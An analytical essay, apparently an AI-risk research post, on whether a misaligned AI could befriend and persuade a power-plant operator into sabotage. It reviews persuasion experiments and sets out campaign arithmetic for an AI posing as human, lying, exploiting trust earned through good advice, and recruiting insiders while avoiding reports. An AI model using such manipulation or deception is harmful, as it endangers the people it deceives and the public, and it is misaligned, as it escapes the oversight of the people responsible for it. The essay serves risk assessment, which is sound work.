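People want incompatible things. An operator may want to be a good colleague and also want to see the manager humiliated, and which desire the operator acts on may depend on the day. An influencer who could control that choice at the right moment wouldn't need to give the operator a new goal.

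Philosophers and economists use a "money pump" to illustrate the danger of inconsistent wants. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Starting with tea, they will pay a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to get the tea back. They end up with the same drink and three pence poorer, having agreed to every swap. In online discussions of superhuman persuasion, one supporter treats this as a guide to how far persuasion could go, since anyone who can see the inconsistencies in a person's wants can exploit them. The same supporter thinks that within five years, individuals could be persuaded at a level well beyond what humans can achieve.

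The argument works only if sabotage would serve something the operator already wants. It might for an operator with a grudge. With a contented operator, the influencer would have to use wants that most people share. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* lists several, including romantic love, religious awe, adventure and the pleasure of feeling cleverer than others. Nearly everyone has at least one of these, and any of them could become a reason for sabotage if the operator believed, say, that sabotage would save somebody they loved. But the influencer would have to make that reason strong enough to outweigh prison and the harm to colleagues. The money pump doesn't show that this is possible, because each swap costs only a penny and people's preferences about drinks are probably much less stable than their preferences about prison.

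Unstable wants also make people harder to control. If a late-night conversation can strengthen one want, a good night's sleep or a kind word from a colleague can weaken it again. Suppose the operator has ten occasions to reconsider before the act, with an 80% chance each time of still choosing sabotage. If the occasions are independent, the chance of choosing it all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The true figure could be higher, because people who have started something often feel committed to it. Some damage also takes only a moment to do, which leaves fewer chances to reconsider.

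### Months instead of minutes

Most experiments on persuasion last a few minutes. Barnes thinks their small effects may be misleading, because the main limit on persuaders is the time they have to talk to people individually. The propaganda studies she cites found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, but usually after very little exposure. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She argues that a friend or partner probably has much more influence, and an AI could spend as much time with someone as a partner does.

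She admits that good data on partners are hard to get. One reason is that people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell how much partners influence each other. Partners may also share a home, money and children, unlike online friends.

Barnes described three kinds of persuasive AI, each of which would have to succeed with about half of people. For each, she estimated the chance that it would be technically possible, with about $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

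| Kind of AI | What would happen to the person | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Trusts the AI above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | Forms an emotional bond over some months, and is influenced as if by a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Relies on the AI's advice more than on human friends', and lets it filter the news | 30% |

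She calls these "very made-up numbers". All three outcomes concern trust or opinions. Even the most ambitious one doesn't require the person to harm anyone, so someone could accept her whole argument and still doubt that the operator would break the pump.

Barnes has a good answer to the finding that effects fade, as they did in the experiment with elite debaters. The persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if the person comes back before it wears off. Suppose each day's conversation moves an opinion by one point, and 90% of the total effect survives until the next day. The effect then levels off at 10 points, where each day's gain only replaces what has faded. If 99% survives, it levels off at 100 points. A small difference in how much people retain can matter more than the strength of any one conversation. In practice, later conversations probably have less effect than earlier ones.

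Long contact may also change how people listen to an AI. The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a very capable AI will usually be in a person's interest, which makes a salesman the wrong comparison. In its hypothetical example, a politician asks an AI for evidence against a false accusation the AI has made, and gets only the weakest counterarguments. Several other sources seem to confirm the accusation, but they all trace back to the same AI. An assistant that handles most of what someone reads could do this, but it would be much harder for an online friend who can only send messages. In any case, the politician does harm unknowingly, as a result of believing a lie.

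AI also has practical advantages over a human friend. *Artificial Influence* points out that an AI can check in as often as is useful, while a doctor may see a patient only every few months, and that an AI can stay patient with people who exhaust everyone else. It also lists disadvantages, including AI's lack of a body and first-hand experience, and many people's distrust of new technology. An AI that passes for human avoids that distrust but has to keep up the lie for months.

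More time also gives other people more chances to intervene. If there is a 3% chance each week that a relative, colleague or employer discovers the friendship and stops it, the chance that it survives 26 weeks is 0.97²⁶, or about 45%. At 10% a week, the chance of survival falls to about 6%. These rates are invented, and the real rate might be much lower for a very isolated operator. But a persuader who has to influence one particular operator can't choose how isolated that operator is.

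## The case that slightly better persuasion would be enough

An AI that wants some plant damaged, and doesn't mind which, can avoid operators whose families read their messages. It could befriend a thousand others, let most of the friendships lapse, and continue with the few who seem receptive. It wouldn't have to control any of them, or understand them better than an ordinary friend does.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that slightly better persuasion would be enough for an AI seeking political power. The AI would support "a portfolio of human proxies" and put more effort into those who make progress, so it wouldn't depend on any one of them being lucky. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI of intermediate ability that would do better to win supporters gradually, because a failed grab for weapons would probably get it shut down. Both posts are about gaining power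 on a large scale, which takes many supporters, whereas one person may be able to break a pump in an afternoon. But people who help a rising politician needn't think they are doing anything wrong.

An AI would need to be much less persuasive under this view than under rival ones. Barnes's estimates in *Risks from AI persuasion* were for systems that could persuade about half of people, while here persuading one in a thousand might be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is already slightly better than the best humans at changing opinions by text. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, notes that humans could match the AI only under artificial constraints. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* had expected AI to surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution has rewarded persuasive humans for so long. AI's win over human debaters suggests that humans'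 evolutionary advantage was smaller than it seemed, at least in text.

### Finding the willing few

The post's main evidence that such people exist is "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop during long conversations with chatbots. The author says some people have wrecked their lives this way just for the feeling of being historically important or unusually clever. The author concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect healthier people too.

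These people come from the general public, though, and the argument depends on people with access to a plant. Another commenter imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that several engineers and security experts become attached to and that helps them work together. But the commenter admits that the people they have seen fall in love with chatbots are mostly older and about four fifths women, which doesn't match those professions. That is only one person's impression, but susceptible people may seldom have access to a control room, particularly if employers screen their staff.

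The post also acknowledges that adults are hard to convert to a religion, and that religions have grown mostly by other means, such as high birth rates and conquest. This difficulty is a much smaller obstacle for someone who wants one saboteur than for someone who wants a mass movement.

The friend whose debate with the author led to the post raises a stronger objection. He thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that somebody would already have used any easy way to gain it. The same reasoning applies to recruiting insiders. Governments and criminals have long wanted insiders and can also approach many people, yet the saboteurs they have recruited online have mostly been paid outsiders, not insiders won over by friendship.

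The best reply is that befriending people takes a lot of human time. An hour a day for six months comes to about 180 hours per operator, so befriending a thousand operators would take roughly 100 working years. If one in a thousand agreed, all that work would produce a single broken pump. An AI could do the same work for the cost of the computing, so the rarity of such campaigns in the past is weak evidence of how well they would work once they became cheap.

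### Trust earned through good advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its author expects most people to do "slightly crazy" things, meaning things that those around them don't currently accept, and doubts that an AI adviser would need to get them to do anything much stranger.

Most of the reasons to believe such an AI are unrelated to the claim it is making. It has been right before, colleagues rely on it too, and it can usually present a request as consistent with how people already see themselves. Distrust also puts people at a disadvantage, because a politician who checks everything will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't. The AI could often mislead people just by choosing which true facts to mention. Its users would have to be careful every time, because it would need to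 succeed only occasionally.

Suppose an AI has given an operator sound maintenance advice for two years, and then recommends a setting that wrecks the pump. The operator may well apply it without knowing it will cause damage. If the AI instead admits that the pump will break but falsely warns of a worse accident otherwise, its record of good advice would make the warning more believable. That record would help much less if the AI asked the operator to break the pump as a favour.

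A commenter on the post objects that this is deference to a competent adviser rather than persuasion. Politicians already depend on technical experts who exaggerate the dangers in their own fields, and democracies have survived it. The commenter expects AI to cause similar trouble, unless events become so hard to follow that leaders have to defer on everything.

Cody Rushing, who wrote the post, replied that an AI would be both an adviser and a personal assistant, summarising the documents and conversations its user relies on. Human advisers have had trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and the decision-makers have still done nearly all the important thinking themselves. Rushing also partly conceded the point, doubting that the AI's ability to persuade even "needs to be that good".

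An AI that uses its reputation to get its way is still persuading in the broad sense, but the commenter is right that this takes a different ability from winning an argument. An experiment with a 14-minute chat won't measure that ability, because the AI has no record with the participant. The defences also differ. Rushing's post suggests having AIs with conflicting goals expose each other's lies, which could help an operator who wants good advice, but an operator who is in love with the AI is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

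An AI adviser can start trying to persuade people when they question its advice. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which 72 employees of the consultancy BCG used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they probed its suggestions, GPT-4 argued back, a response the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Asking the same AI to check its own advice is therefore a weak safeguard.

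But people don't always defer to a competent adviser. An article from the Rotman School of Management gives the example of Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, who nearly causes a mutiny by giving life-and-death orders without explaining them. The crew see that he was right only after his plan has worked. A new AI adviser would have the same problem, so it would have to give good advice for some time before it could exploit anyone's trust.

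### The arithmetic of many approaches

Approaching more people gives an AI more chances of success, but also more chances of being reported to the police. Suppose it befriends operators one after another. Each operator commits the sabotage with probability p, reports the AI with probability r, or does neither, in which case the AI moves on to the next. The campaign ends with the first success or the first report.

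Let S be the chance that a success comes first. Either the current operator commits the sabotage, or the friendship fades and the AI is back where it started:

S = p + (1 − p − r) × S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + r)

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or r.

| Chance of sabotage (p) | Chance of a report (r) | Chance that success comes first | Average number of approaches before the campaign ends |
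|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 20 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 67 |

The number of people the AI could approach doesn't appear in the formula. In the top row, somebody usually reports the friend after about 20 approaches, so being able to befriend a million people wouldn't help. Only the ratio of p to r matters, so making reports ten times rarer helps the AI exactly as much as making sabotage ten times more likely.

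Even 0.1% may be too high. The earlier table of five steps, which also used invented numbers, put the starting chance of sabotage from one approach at 1 in 100,000. With that value of p and a 5% chance that each approach is reported, sabotage would come before a report in only about 1 in 5,000 campaigns.

The formula also gives reason to doubt that slightly better persuasion would be enough. In the study with the debaters, AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the humans did. If p rose in the same proportion, from 0.1% to 0.15%, the chance of success in the top row would go from 2% to 3%. A small gain in skill would be enough only if human persuaders were nearly good enough already. Otherwise the AI's advantage would have to come from something else, such as the low cost of each friendship.

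### When only certain people will do

So far, agreement from any operator at any plant has been enough. The next table uses the same three pairs of values but changes who has to agree.

| Who has to agree | p = 0.1%, r = 5% | p = 1%, r = 5% | p = 1%, r = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| Any two people | 0.04% | 3% | 44% |
| One particular person | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two particular people | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

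If the plan needs the person in one particular post, the AI gets only one attempt, and its chance of success is p. In the last column, the chance falls from 67% to 1%. To get back to 67%, the AI would have to succeed with two out of every three people it tried, which is close to the power that people expect if they believe AI could model individuals at a superhuman level.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the heads of AI companies the most obvious targets. The author thinks they would be unusually easy to persuade, because they expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have helped to build. That may be so, but there are only a handful of them, so an AI that failed to persuade one would have few others to try.

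Some organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action. The figures for recruiting any two people are the square of the chance of recruiting any one, which assumes that the first recruit waits quietly while the AI looks for a second. These figures are too high for most plants, because the two recruits would also need to work in the same place at the same time. The figures for two particular people are p squared, which assumes that their answers are independent. Two colleagues with the same grievance might both agree far more often than that. The first recruit might also win over the second, who already knows and trusts them, or the second might report both the first recruit and the AI.

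### Where the assumptions could fail

The least realistic assumption is that one report would stop all further approaches. The University of Portsmouth quotes Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, as saying that MI5 had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. He was promoting an app that helps people check unknown contacts. TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets* gives a later MI5 figure of more than 20,000 people approached. *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (Hui, 2025) reports a new alert about Chinese "outreach at scale" to parliamentary staff, economists and officials, which the Chinese embassy called a fabrication.

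The approaches apparently continued after that alert too. The South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026) covers a June warning from the FBI, MI5 and other agencies. By October, the American Enterprise Institute had published a commentary titled *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026). One of the two MI5 figures counts approaches and the other counts people, so they don't prove that the campaign doubled. The recruiters also wanted information, not sabotage. But the record suggests that an organisation can lose a fake profile and carry on with the rest.

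If each friendship has a chance p of success and a chance r of being reported, and the campaign ends only at the kth report, the chance of at least one success before then is 1 − (r / (p + r))ᵏ. With p at 0.1% and r at 5%, that chance is 2% if the first report ends the campaign, and about 50% if the campaign can last until its 35th. Lasting that long might take several hundred friendships, so an AI's low costs would matter. But a report that a stranger wanted a power plant damaged would probably bring a stronger response than a report of a suspicious job offer.

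The formula also treats p and r as fixed. If the AI chooses operators at random, differences between them don't matter, because the average values of p and r give the right answer. An AI that could recognise receptive operators in advance would do better than the formula predicts. It would do worse once it had used up the most receptive operators, or once a warning had reached the others.

An AI could also approach many people at once, but this could backfire if people report sooner than they agree. Suppose the AI befriends 1,000 operators at once, each with a 1% chance of agreeing (p) and a 0.5% chance of reporting (r), and everyone who is going to report does so before anyone commits sabotage. The campaign then succeeds only if nobody reports. The chance of that is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%, compared with a 67% chance of success if the AI approaches operators one at a time. The real order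 of events is unknown, and many operators would have nothing alarming to report until they heard the harmful request.

The number of operators is also limited. If only 50 people have the right access, the 67% falls to about 35%, because the AI often runs out of people before anyone agrees or reports. One success may also achieve little, since the recruit might break a pump that the plant can replace by morning.

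Finally, whoever runs the campaign has to think it is worth the risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that many classic accounts of AI risk assume an AI could take over the world very easily. Without that assumption, the AI's choice about whether to try is much more complicated. An AI acting for itself might not start a campaign with a 98% chance of exposing it, but a criminal group with disposable accounts would have less to lose.

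### Four points that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement between the sceptics, the believers in a superhuman model of one person and the holders of this middle view comes down to four questions:

1. Do the effects of persuasion survive as the act becomes more costly? AI can get people to sign petitions and give away small sums. Sceptics expect its influence to run out long before an act that could mean prison. The middle view needs it to last in only a few people.
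2. Does trust carry over to harmful requests? If asking for sabotage destroys the trust that months of friendship have built, as Mercier's account of vigilance implies, then p stays close to zero however many people the AI befriends. A record of good advice would help only with requests that the operator could see as justified.
3. Does knowing the individual add much? A persuader who must succeed with a chosen person depends on this, and would have to search a simulation of that person for an approach that works. A persuader who can move on to somebody else may need only enough knowledge to tell who is receptive.
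4. Will any willing person do? If the attacker needs a particular post-holder, or two people on the same shift, approaching thousands of others achieves nothing. If any operator at any plant will do, the sceptics could be right about nearly everyone and the attacker could still get a saboteur.

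## How far AI conversations change opinions and prompt small actions

Researchers have measured how far a short conversation with an AI changes opinions, and whether it gets people to sign a petition, give away part of a pound or choose one book over another. The results show how persuasive AI is when people have little to lose. Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI asks someone to commit sabotage, such as breaking a pump.

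In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 AI models argue for one side of 707 political issues in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Across all versions tested, AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. A single 200-word message from an AI moved opinions by 6 or 7 points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 40 to 50% larger.

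### What makes an AI more persuasive

The team varied the models in several ways and measured how much each change added:

| Change | Added effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 pp |
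| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (leading commercial models) | 0.6 pp |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

Model size had a modest effect. The team estimated that 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would add 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the team treats as equal in size, differed by more than that because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. This suggests that persuasiveness may not grow in step with general intelligence. But the estimate extends a trend line well beyond the data, and newer models differ from those of 2025 in more than size.

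Picking the best of several replies is a crude version of rehearsing on a simulation. The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how each possible reply would change the participant's opinion, then sent the reply predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an attacker may not need a company's most advanced system or need to get past its safeguards. The leading commercial models gained much less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Their smaller gains give little early support to the idea that search will make AI vastly more persuasive, though this search looked only one message ahead.

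Personal information added even less, never more than one point. The models received the participant's initial opinion, their explanation of it and, in some versions, nine further facts such as age and party. If the most persuasive argument differed greatly from person to person, even this much information should probably have helped more. But it is very little compared with six months of messages, and researchers disagree about how much personalisation helps.

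The number of facts predicted persuasion much better. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The claims didn't have to be accurate. Overall, 81% were rated accurate in fact-checking, but telling the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts cut its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

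Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on support for a policy rose slightly with the instruction, from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0.

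Facts may also be less useful for persuading people who know the subject. In the study with the elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A power plant operator has probably thought much more about pumps than about the minimum wage, and so may be harder to persuade about pumps.

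### AI against human persuaders

Earlier AI systems were about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference close to zero between AI and human persuasiveness, although individual results varied widely. Their search ended in May 2025, and the studies covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Most comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not respond to objections.

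Hackenburg and colleagues then tested newer models in conversation against five groups of human persuaders. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
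| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

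AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the team held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

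The operator's online friend has to pass for human, so it can't send 300 words in under a second and must give up the speed that helped the AI beat the debaters. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion, and it could talk to thousands of people at once. Speed also matters less over months. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and a friend who writes 500 words a day would pass that total on the fourth day. An AI adviser that is open about being an AI could keep its full speed.

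World-class debaters and random laypeople were only 3.6 points apart, which sceptics can cite as evidence that humans are close to a ceiling on persuasion. But AI was much more persuasive than the debaters, so the debaters' limit came partly from how fast a person can type, not just from how much a listener will resist.

However, the AI lost its advantage when it had to write at human speed. If it understood people much better than humans do, it should still have won by choosing better words. It may have been at some disadvantage, though, because its instructions came from research on longer messages full of facts. The systems in this study seem to combine superhuman output with roughly expert human judgement about what to say.

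The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A relative or close friend might be more persuasive than a champion debater, but no one has tested AI against people's friends or relatives.

Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign advertising. A conversation with AI raised support by 20.3 points for letting immigrants in the country illegally qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could respond to objections.

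### Persuading people of things that aren't true

A friend who wants someone to damage a plant will probably have to lie, because there are few good reasons to do it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well lying works. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

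In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and trusted AI more afterward. The studies had no control group, but similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief after conversations about something else.

When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. In the *Science* study, by contrast, telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The results probably differ because most political positions have plenty of facts to support them and most conspiracy theories don't. The case for breaking a pump is more like a conspiracy theory in this respect, so an AI restricted to the truth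 would probably be much less able to persuade the operator.

Participants in the debater study were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the participant felt that their partner had lied. This counts against the idea that vigilance protects people, though Mercier could reply that the claims passed the first check because people had no firm views on the subjects. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that participants already half believed.

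A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. This correction came immediately, before the new belief had time to settle. An operator who keeps a friendship secret may never hear a correction at all.

The fourth study comes closest to testing whether persuasion holds when people have something to lose by acting on it. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four AI models raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when they argued for the theory. But the share of people who would publicly post in favour rose by less than 9 points with each of the three, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. The other model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theory, and belief fell. When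 AI argued against a theory, people's willingness to post in its favour dropped by 24 points.

People whom an AI had led to believe something dubious were apparently reluctant to say so in public. Fear of looking foolish online may have been enough to hold them back, and prison is a far worse consequence. But the posts were hypothetical, and someone who keeps quiet in public might still act in private, where they wouldn't face ridicule.

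### Signatures, donations and purchases

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people actually signed petitions after talking with an AI. Their two experiments included 14,779 people in the UK, and the conversations averaged seven minutes. Each experiment covered eight causes, including child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The AI raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. These effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in other petition experiments the team reviewed.

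The effects on other acts were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. A conversation with AI added 2.3 clicks on average, and this increase was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. This may be a small sign that the effect weakens as an act becomes more tedious, since clicking repeatedly is duller than entering a name and an email address to sign a petition.

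The donations also hint at how AI's influence changes as the stakes rise. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and AI raised the average donation from it by 8p. For the £2 and £4 bonuses, the increase was 12p. If equal numbers of people received each bonus, the increase for the two smaller bonuses must have been about 4p. The increase was therefore roughly 5% of the smaller bonuses and 4% of the larger ones. This slight fall as the amount at stake rose fourfold is mildly reassuring, but people had only just been given the money, and no one can extrapolate from £4 to the risk of a prison sentence.

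The eight approaches to persuasion compared in the second experiment raised the share of people who signed the petition by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, and a combination of all the approaches did best. Their effects on support for the petition varied far more, from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight at getting them to sign. The versions of the AI that participants said taught them the most also changed opinions the most (a correlation of 0.85 or more in both experiments), but they were no better at getting signatures.

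The second experiment, like the first, found no clear correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing (0.18 across the eight approaches, compared with 0.05 in the first). But with so few data points, even a true correlation of 0.5 could have produced both results. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not people, so they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to what they sign. The poor results from using facts are better evidence that changing minds and getting people to act are different skills.

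The speed result might not apply to actions, for the same reason. AI's lead over the debaters depended on sending more facts, and facts did little to get people to sign. An AI that had to write like a human might therefore keep more of its lead when asking people to do something, but nobody has tested this.

AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition. But the extra signatures it prompted came mostly from supporters who hadn't got round to signing.

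The debater study also tested whether AI could raise more in donations than 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and AI raised it by 21.3p, a lead of 14.7p. Much of that lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 points higher with AI, and this figure is more relevant to sabotage, which is usually a yes-or-no choice. About four and a half months later, the team gave the same people another £1, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

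An experiment on shopping found the largest effect on a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with 27% after talking to a chatbot that didn't try to persuade them and 22% with ordinary placement in search results. Picking at random would have given 20%. Most people probably have little reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another, so it isn't surprising that a recommendation can decide which one they choose.

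### Whether these effects are modest

These effects are large for a conversation of a few minutes. In the debater study, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. But the participants gave up only a few pence, an email address or an opinion they may not have held very strongly. They were also paid to take part, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

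Fading effects can still add up to a large one if the conversations are repeated. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 40% remains after a month and the effect fades at a constant rate, about 97% remains from one day to the next. By Barnes's reasoning, if a daily conversation shifted opinion by one point each time, the total shift would then level off at about 33 points, far more than any single conversation achieved. The real rate probably isn't constant, because at that rate almost nothing would have remained at the debater study's follow-up, but about a seventh of AI's effect did. Nobody has tested daily conversations, though a week-long experiment on scams has tested trust built up over several days.

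Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, questions whether experimental results carry over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that beats expert persuaders in experiments, so there should be visible signs of its effects by now, but Tadepalli finds none. The argument is fairly strong against claims about elections, where many people are looking for such effects. It is weaker for private conversations, because persuading one operator would leave little for outsiders to see. Campaigns are also only beginning to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

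One field test did find a strong effect. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts did better than 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test on similar material, raters had put GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the test unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI to cause serious harm would lie too. Still, unlike an operator, these readers had asked to hear opposing arguments.

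Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, sets out four levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that AI is between the first two, using a very broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, mass persuasion, deception and inventing ideologies. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in experiments, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion there seems to be in the world. Linch also thinks donations of less than a pound may not predict larger ones.

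This is a reasonable judgement about persuasion as a whole, but it has the same weakness as Tadepalli's argument. The experiments support a much higher rating for text conversations with strangers about policy, since AI beat some of the best debaters in the world. There is hardly any experimental evidence about befriending an operator over six months, so the overall rating could be too high or too low for that case.

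### What each side can take from the experiments

Sceptics can fairly say that no experiment here shows an AI getting people to do something they would have refused to do. The extra signatures came mostly from sympathisers, and people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory were slow to promote it. But the researchers asked only for hypothetical acts or ones that most people would consider harmless, so they did not properly test the sceptics' central claim. The results would have been the same whether a harmful request always failed or worked on one person in 500.

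The evidence gives the least support to the idea that AI could persuade someone by building a superhuman model of that person. Personal information added less than half a point, and the estimate of 26.1 points came from settings that work well on people in general. Nine facts about a person and nine minutes of conversation don't test what AI could do with thousands of messages and a year, but the idea still depends on abilities nobody has demonstrated.

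The middle view fits the results best, because a persuader who can try one operator after another benefits from being good at getting already sympathetic people to act. Those people could be hard to find. Costello and colleagues found that the most easily persuaded quarter of their participants shifted only about twice as far as the least easily persuaded quarter. Trust in AI predicted who would be easy to persuade, but age, politics and religion didn't. An attacker couldn't identify receptive operators from a professional profile and would have to talk to them first.

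Someone who supports a petition already approves of signing it, but an operator who resents the manager may still be horrified by the idea of breaking the pump.

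## Whether trust and obedience extend to harmful requests

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the operator's case. Each participant spent seven days getting to know two strangers on WhatsApp, one a person and the other an AI posing as one. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install an app. 46% of participants installed the app that the AI suggested, and 18% installed the one that the human suggested.

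Participants also trusted the AI more. The difference was clearest on questionnaires about emotional trust and feeling connected, but on a scale of how reliable the partner seemed, it was small enough that it could have been chance. Participants sent the AI between 70 and 80% of all their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". A few suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise.

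This result is surprising after the study with the elite debaters, in which AI lost its lead once it had to write at human speed. Gressel's AI wrote short messages and often waited minutes before answering, so it can't have won by sending more facts. The team thinks it won partly by being a good listener. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a field experiment in which good listening added nothing to persuasion, though installing a friend's app is different from adopting their political views. The human partners may also have been easy to beat. They were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work, and a professional scammer might have tried harder.

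Only 22 of the 32 people who started the study finished it, and most came from a university community. The 46% and 18% are therefore about ten people and four people. Because every participant heard both requests, chance alone would produce a gap this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The evidence on overall trust is stronger, since chance alone would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

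The humans and the AI also recommended different apps. The humans recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some participants may simply have wanted more. Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so nobody knows how many would have kept talking by choice. In terms of the five steps to sabotage, the experiment guaranteed contact, measured trust and made a harmless request, but it didn't make a harmful one. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% doesn't predict how many people would hand over money.

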